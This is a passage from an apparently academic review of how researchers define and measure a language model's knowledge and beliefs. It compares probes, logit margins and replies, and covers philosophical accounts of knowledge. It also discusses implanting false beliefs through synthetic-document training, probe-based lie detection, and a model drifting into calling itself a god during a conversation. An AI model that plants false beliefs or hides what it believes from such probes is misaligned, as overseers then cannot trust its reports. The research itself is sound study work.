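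Consistent role-play is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a claim was true. It pretended well on ordinary questions, but much worse when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it dropped many claims that the SDF models kept. The SDF models therefore aren't pretending in the way a prompted model does.

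Training can also teach a model to pretend a claim is true, but this behaves differently from implanted belief. The researchers trained models on conversations that began with a statement that a claim was false and an instruction to act as if it were true. When they removed that instruction, the models no longer asserted the claim. But training on documents clearly labelled as false still implanted all but the egregious claims. Whether the model learned to play a part seems to matter more than whether the documents were labelled false.

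All these controls work by giving the model a reason to step out of the role, so they can't detect a role it never leaves. Sutradhar and Roger accept a similar limit for claims about the model's own situation, such as that a simulated office is real. They don't say their model believes these claims, because its behavior can't show whether it believes them or is going along with what it was told.

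Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts gave the models no such reason. All were cooperative requests about the same case, and none challenged an earlier answer or penalized honesty. The inverse-cube model would probably look coherent if it were tested only on physics problems. If it were also asked to find the error in a text, its answers would no longer fit together, because the hidden number inferred from its calculations would wrongly predict that it accepts the law.

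## Defining a model's knowledge when the methods disagree

A model can calculate with an inverse-cube law of gravity and still call that law false when it reads it in a text. It passes one test of belief and fails another, so it is tempting to conclude that one of the tests must be faulty. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A model either knows a fact or does not.
2. A sound method reports which.
3. Two methods disagree about whether a model knows a certain fact.
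4. Therefore at least one of the methods is unsound.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to keep both methods has to reject a premise.

In a hypothetical test, researchers ask a model in separate conversations whether each of Rwanda's four neighbours lies south of it. Only Burundi does, since Uganda lies to the north, Tanzania to the east and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to the west.

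| Country | Reply | Logit margin, YES minus NO | Probe's probability that it is south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | NO | −1 | 0.90 |
| Tanzania | NO | −3.5 | 0.15 |
| Uganda | NO | −4 | 0.10 |
| DR Congo | NO | −5 | 0.05 |

The model is wrong about Burundi, but Burundi has the highest margin and the probe also ranks it highest. When the researchers steer the model by adding the probe's truth direction to its activations, neither the replies nor the margins change.

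### Whether knowledge is all or nothing

The reply and the margin don't really conflict here. The model replies NO because the margin is below zero, so the reply keeps only the margin's sign and drops its size. Researchers lose similar information whenever they turn a probability into a verdict. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 90% and a probe gives the right one 55%, the two verdicts flatly contradict each other, even though the probe is nearly undecided.

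Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that most disagreements between output probabilities and probes involve this kind of uncertainty. They tested two older open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with a linear probe on the final layer, and sorted the disagreements by how confident each method was.

| Type of disagreement | Output probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Confident and wrong | Unsure |
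| "Deception" | Confident and wrong | Confident and right |
| Heterogeneity | More accurate on some questions | More accurate on others |

They took the word "deception" from earlier studies and don't mean that the models intended to mislead anyone. The questions came from the datasets BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into a search engine), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims). The last column below shows the accuracy of a weighted average of the two methods' probabilities.

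| Dataset and model | Output probabilities | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | No gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | No gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe was more accurate every time, but on BoolQ and SciQ the outputs were right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Confident contradictions were rare there. Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on it. The outputs scored close to 50% on CREAK, which is what a misplaced threshold would produce if about half the claims were true. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each dataset and think a better one would probably have changed the CREAK results a lot.

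The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on labelled answers and the models were not. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on labelled answers too, its outputs beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

If knowledge comes in degrees, the four-step argument is weaker but not defeated. Someone could restate it to say that a model has some degree of confidence in each fact, that a sound method measures that degree, and that two methods that give 90% and 55% for the same fact can't both be sound.

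Heterogeneity is more damaging to the argument, which assumes that every method measures the same single record. The weighted average beat the probe in four of the six tests, so the outputs must have carried information that the probe missed. Liu and colleagues infer that the models encode some of this information in a form that a linear probe can't read. A network can therefore hold information about one subject in several places and forms, and there may be no single record for every method to measure.

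### What a sound method has to report

A method for finding knowledge can be reliable when it detects knowledge and still miss some of what a model knows. A model that names Burundi under many open-ended wordings of a question very probably has the information, but a model that fails under one wording may have it too. Similarly, Liu and colleagues point out that a model may be using information even when a probe fails to find it.

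If a method is reliable only when it finds knowledge, it can miss knowledge that another method finds without either method being unsound. The failed steering in the Burundi case is an unreliable negative result of this kind, because a direction that classifies well can steer badly.

A more radical response makes knowledge relative to a method. The model then knows *by probing* that Burundi is south of Rwanda but doesn't know it *by asking*, much as someone can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. The two results no longer conflict because they describe different properties. Gekhman and colleagues partly take this approach, since their ranking definition gives a model a separate knowledge score for each scoring function.

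Defining knowledge as whatever a method outputs makes it impossible for the method to be wrong. For example, a probe that detects whether a question contains the letter k perfectly satisfies the conditions of contrast-consistent search. Under this definition, the model would "know" answers that depend only on the question's spelling.

Lying depends on what the speaker believes, so if a model has a different belief under each method, lying also has no clear meaning. The same reply can be a lie when judged by the probe and honest when judged by the margin, and no further fact would settle which it is. Researchers already have to rely on one kind of lie detection to check another.

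If the methods measured separate kinds of knowledge, their frequent agreement would also be a coincidence. Margins and probes rank logic exercises similarly, and a strong model's stated probability predicts most of its choices. More plausibly, the methods pick up some of the same information, but imperfectly. Researchers should therefore name the method when they report a result, but they still need an account of what the methods are meant to measure.

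### Five definitions from philosophy

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates five definitions of knowledge from philosophy into tests for language models. Many studies of model knowledge use a much simpler test, which credits a model with a fact if it correctly completes one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is". A model that passes this test might still answer "Hamburg" if the sentence were worded differently.

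All five definitions require the fact to be true, at least from the point of view of whoever knows it. Four of them also require belief, which Fierro and colleagues define as giving a statement high confidence compared with its alternatives. They differ in what else they demand:

- **Consistent true belief.** The model must also believe everything that follows logically from the fact, and nothing that contradicts it.
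- **Justified true belief.** There must be a justification for the belief, such as correct step-by-step reasoning or a training document that states the fact.
- **Knowledge as basic.** Knowledge has no simpler parts, so the model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank". On the loosest reading, that is whatever it says.
- **Virtuous belief.** The model must have reached the belief by aiming at the truth.
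- **Useful belief.** The belief must lead to correct predictions about relevant matters, at least most of the time.

The virtue requirement is meant to exclude beliefs that are true only by luck. Suppose John sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, yet most people would say he doesn't know there is a sheep there.

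The researchers asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about platypuses to show that the definitions can give different results. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. The model therefore fails the test of consistent true belief. It passes the test of justified true belief because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals, and it passes the test of useful belief because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right.

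The strict verdict seems too harsh. Someone who says that mammals don't lay eggs usually means that mammals typically don't, and no person believes everything that follows from what they know. The lenient verdict also has a weakness, since a model's written explanation may not be what led it to the answer. DeepSeek-R1, for example, wrote out reasoning after it had already settled on an answer.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and about a third computer scientists. Respondents rated each definition from 1 to 5. Below, ratings of 4 or 5 count as agreeing, and ratings of 1 or 2 as disagreeing.

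| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtuous belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful belief | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Both groups liked the virtue definition, which researchers have the least idea how to test in a model. Experiments on language models mostly use loose versions of consistent or useful belief, which the philosophers tended to reject. Survey respondents weren't told that consistent belief includes believing all the logical consequences of one's beliefs, so they may have rated a weaker definition.

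The groups also disagreed about whether language models know anything now. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. Larger shares of both groups, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists, thought that models could know things in theory.

These definitions don't settle disagreements between methods. Most of them depend on whether a model gives a statement high confidence, and a probe and a reply can still give different results about that.

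### Four conditions on an internal state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) address measurement more directly. The two philosophers, who had already shown that early truth probes failed on negated statements, propose four conditions for counting a pattern of activations as a belief. Each invented example below meets three of the conditions and fails the remaining one.

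| Condition | Requirement | An internal state that fails only this |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where researchers know the answer and expect the model to know it | It describes an imaginary world consistently, on every subject, and guides the model's replies, but is mostly wrong about the real world |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't change when a statement is reworded | It is right about simple statements and guides replies, but marks "The cup is right of the dog" true and "The dog is left of the cup" false |
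| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects | It marks truth in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, and later layers read both correctly |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to output | It is accurate, coherent and uniform, but no later layer reads it |

To test whether a model uses a representation, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest asking it to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out into the rain. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. The test is harder when nobody knows what the model is trying to do, because true beliefs help an honest speaker and a liar equally but lead them to give different replies.

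The accuracy condition is the most debatable. A person who grows up with false maps has false beliefs about geography, and it would be odd to say that they have no beliefs about it. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs help explain why models perform well. They accept that reasonableness might be the better standard for a model trained on specially chosen text.

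Whether a model meets the uniformity condition depends partly on what researchers know how to find. A record scattered across layers might fail the condition today and pass it once someone works out where to look. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the condition is practical. It makes sense as a standard for a useful measurement, but it would be strange as a requirement for belief, because a model could then acquire beliefs when someone built a better probe.

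A state can satisfy the conditions to varying degrees, and the conditions apply to a whole system of representation rather than to a single fact. Researchers would first have to show that a truth direction works well across many statements. They could then use it to read what the model believes about any one of them, even if that belief is false.

### Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), whom Smolin and Wilder quote, set out a version of *interpretationism* in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Interpretationism doesn't require any particular internal state. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that very simple creatures can have beliefs on this view, and that it doesn't presuppose consciousness or intelligence.

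Under interpretationism, a disagreement between methods is an ordinary question about evidence, and the best description of the model's beliefs is the one that predicts the most of the methods' results. Smolin and Wilder provide evidence of this kind by successfully predicting strong models' decisions from a single number per case.

A single reply can fit more than one combination of belief and desire. If a model says that Burundi isn't south of Rwanda, it may believe this and want to be honest, or believe the opposite and want to mislead. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Goldstein and Lederman narrow the options by assuming that models want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue any goals their prompt gives them. That is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary assistant, but we can't assume it when the question is whether the model is honest.

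Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs. Economists often pay people for accurate forecasts, using a formula that rewards honesty. For example, someone might receive a dollar minus the squared error of their forecast. A person who thinks rain is 70% likely and says so earns 79 cents on average, but saying 90% would earn them only 75 cents. A model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore prefer to examine the model's internals, which researchers can access far better than they can a human brain.

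These approaches can be combined. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines both internal representations and dispositions to act. Behaviour can show that it is useful to attribute a belief to a model, and researchers can then use activations to help decide between explanations that predict the same replies.

### Whether a bare model can know anything

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues that a language model by itself doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. The model performs the same operation when it completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" as when it completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", although only the first completion states a fact about the real world.

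Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle twinkle" would mean knowing *that twinkle twinkle little*, which makes no sense. Shanahan does accept that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's training goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and humans came to track the truth about many things because this helped them reproduce. A model might likewise represent what is true because that helps it predict text. This answers the claim that predicting words *rules out* knowledge, and the experiments with probes and steering give some evidence that models represent truth.

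The reply doesn't answer Shanahan's other argument, that a bare model can't check its words against the world or people's judgments. Shanahan allows that a larger system built around a model could in principle have beliefs, but thinks a simple question-answering program doesn't. An assistant that can search the web or run a calculation before it answers can do at least some of the checking that such a program can't.

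*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason for doubt. Tracks in snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know about the animals. Representing the world isn't enough for belief either, because a belief is a state that is mistaken if it is false. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant makes a mistake if they believe they are, but not if they imagine it.

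Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so a false but simple picture of the world would serve its purpose if it improved the model's predictions. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only pretraining may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Rewarding truthful answers in post-training could change this by making truth part of the purpose of the model's internal states. In practice, post-training rewards truth only partly, since reward models often give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake.

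No method in this field could detect the difference Hofweber and colleagues describe. Truth probes work on models both with and without post-training, and a probe doesn't show what a state is for. Replacing "knows" with "encodes" would therefore change no experimental results. The choice matters more for words such as "lie", which imply more than that the speaker contains some information.

### Whose knowledge the methods measure

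"The model" can refer to several things. If a user mentions their birthday, the conversation contains that information, but the trained network does not. If the user asks the assistant to play a medieval doctor, the doctor may hold views on blood that the assistant would reject. Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates for what, if anything, has the mind in such cases, and these candidates apply equally well to knowledge.

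| Possible holder | In its favour | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | It supplies what every conversation has in common | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| One conversation, on one network | Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens | The user may lead it into a different character |
| One conversation, even if the network changes | It lasts as long as the user's exchange does | A new network has to rebuild every internal state from the text |
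| A character, within one conversation | Its beliefs and values fit together | A new character has access to the previous one's stored states |
| A character, wherever the network adopts it | The same mechanisms produce it each time | Its separate conversations share no memories |

David Chalmers favours the third answer. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes what users talk to as a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory. He speaks of its "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman also reject the bare network as the answer, because no single set of beliefs and desires predicts what it does across conversations.

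Beckmann and Butlin think a conversation stops being a single mind if a different network takes over, because some of what that mind holds isn't in the text. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", its activations represented "rabbit" before it wrote the line's first word. A different network that took over after "His hunger" would receive those two words but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit".

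The character a model plays matters for truth probes in particular. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual answers from false ones. The training data included prompts that told the model it was "opposite day", so the probe couldn't simply learn which answer the model was supposed to give. They then replayed a conversation in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

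After the conversation, the probe still ranked factual answers higher on general science questions, but it ranked false answers higher on questions about chakras. The model's replies changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on the chakra questions and only from 99% to 95% on the general ones.

A further experiment counts against the explanation that the model treated the conversation as evidence and revised its beliefs. When the text was an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's output switched back and forth with the side the model was playing, even though evidence doesn't reverse each time the speaker changes. Science fiction stories presented as the model's own writing had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the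 model is playing rather than a lasting change in what it knows.

They tested only a few conversations, and the flips were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. Beckmann and Butlin also cite work in which a model's truth representations stayed largely intact when it played historical figures. So a truth probe sometimes measures the character's view and sometimes something more stable, and researchers can't yet predict which it will measure.

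Two sound methods can therefore disagree because they describe different holders of a belief. A reply from a model playing a role may reflect what the character thinks, while a margin measured in a fresh conversation reflects what the network does by default. The same problem arises without role-play. Smolin and Wilder had models reason about the same case more than once. They could usually predict a model's answers better from other answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning. But answers that followed different reasoning still had some predictive value, so part of what the model "believed" came from the network and part from the individual conversation.

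### The Burundi case under each account

Applied to the model that denied that Burundi is south of Rwanda, the accounts give different verdicts.

| Account | Does the model know it? | Reason, or test still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent true belief | No | It ranks Burundi first but denies the fact when asked |
| Justified true belief | Undecided | Ask for its reasons, or look for the fact in its training text |
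| Knowledge as basic | No, if it knows only what it says | It says the opposite |
| Virtuous belief | Undecided | Find out whether it recalls the answer or guesses |
| Useful belief | Undecided | Ask which country a driver heading south from Kigali, Rwanda's capital, will enter |
| Four conditions | Partly, at most | The probe is accurate here, but nobody has shown that the model uses what it reads |
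| Interpretationism | Probably | Knowledge combined with a habit of replying NO predicts more than ignorance does |
| Shanahan | No | The network encodes the fact, as an encyclopedia does |
| Hofweber and colleagues | Depends on its training | Its states count as beliefs only if training made truth part of their purpose |

Some of these verdicts depend on how much confidence a belief requires. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring the strength of a model's beliefs by its next-token probabilities. If YES and NO are the only options, a margin of −1 gives YES a probability of 27%. The other three margins give about 3%, 2% and 1%. If belief requires a probability above 50%, the model doesn't believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

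But exactly one of these four countries is south of Rwanda, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, not about 32%. If researchers rescale them to do so, Burundi gets 83%. Fierro and colleagues would count this as belief because they compare a statement with its alternatives. The model would also output YES for Burundi in about 27 of every 100 sampled replies, and for each of the other countries in at most about three. An interpretationist could therefore find the pattern without looking at activations.

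The probe adds little evidence that the model knows the answer, because it gives the same ranking as the margins. Both scores put Burundi above every alternative, so none of this knowledge is hidden under the ranking definition. The failed steering adds little evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because it is a negative result. A small steering intervention that corrected the reply without also making the model say YES to Uganda would be much more informative.

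Before trying that, the researchers could ask the model which of the four countries is south of Rwanda. This question avoids the model's habit of replying NO and requires no access to its activations. If the model picked Burundi, then gave directions and described border crossings consistent with that answer, it would know the fact under nearly every account that allows models to know things. If it picked Uganda, the researchers would have to explain why it ranks Burundi first when asked about each country separately but chooses Uganda from a list.
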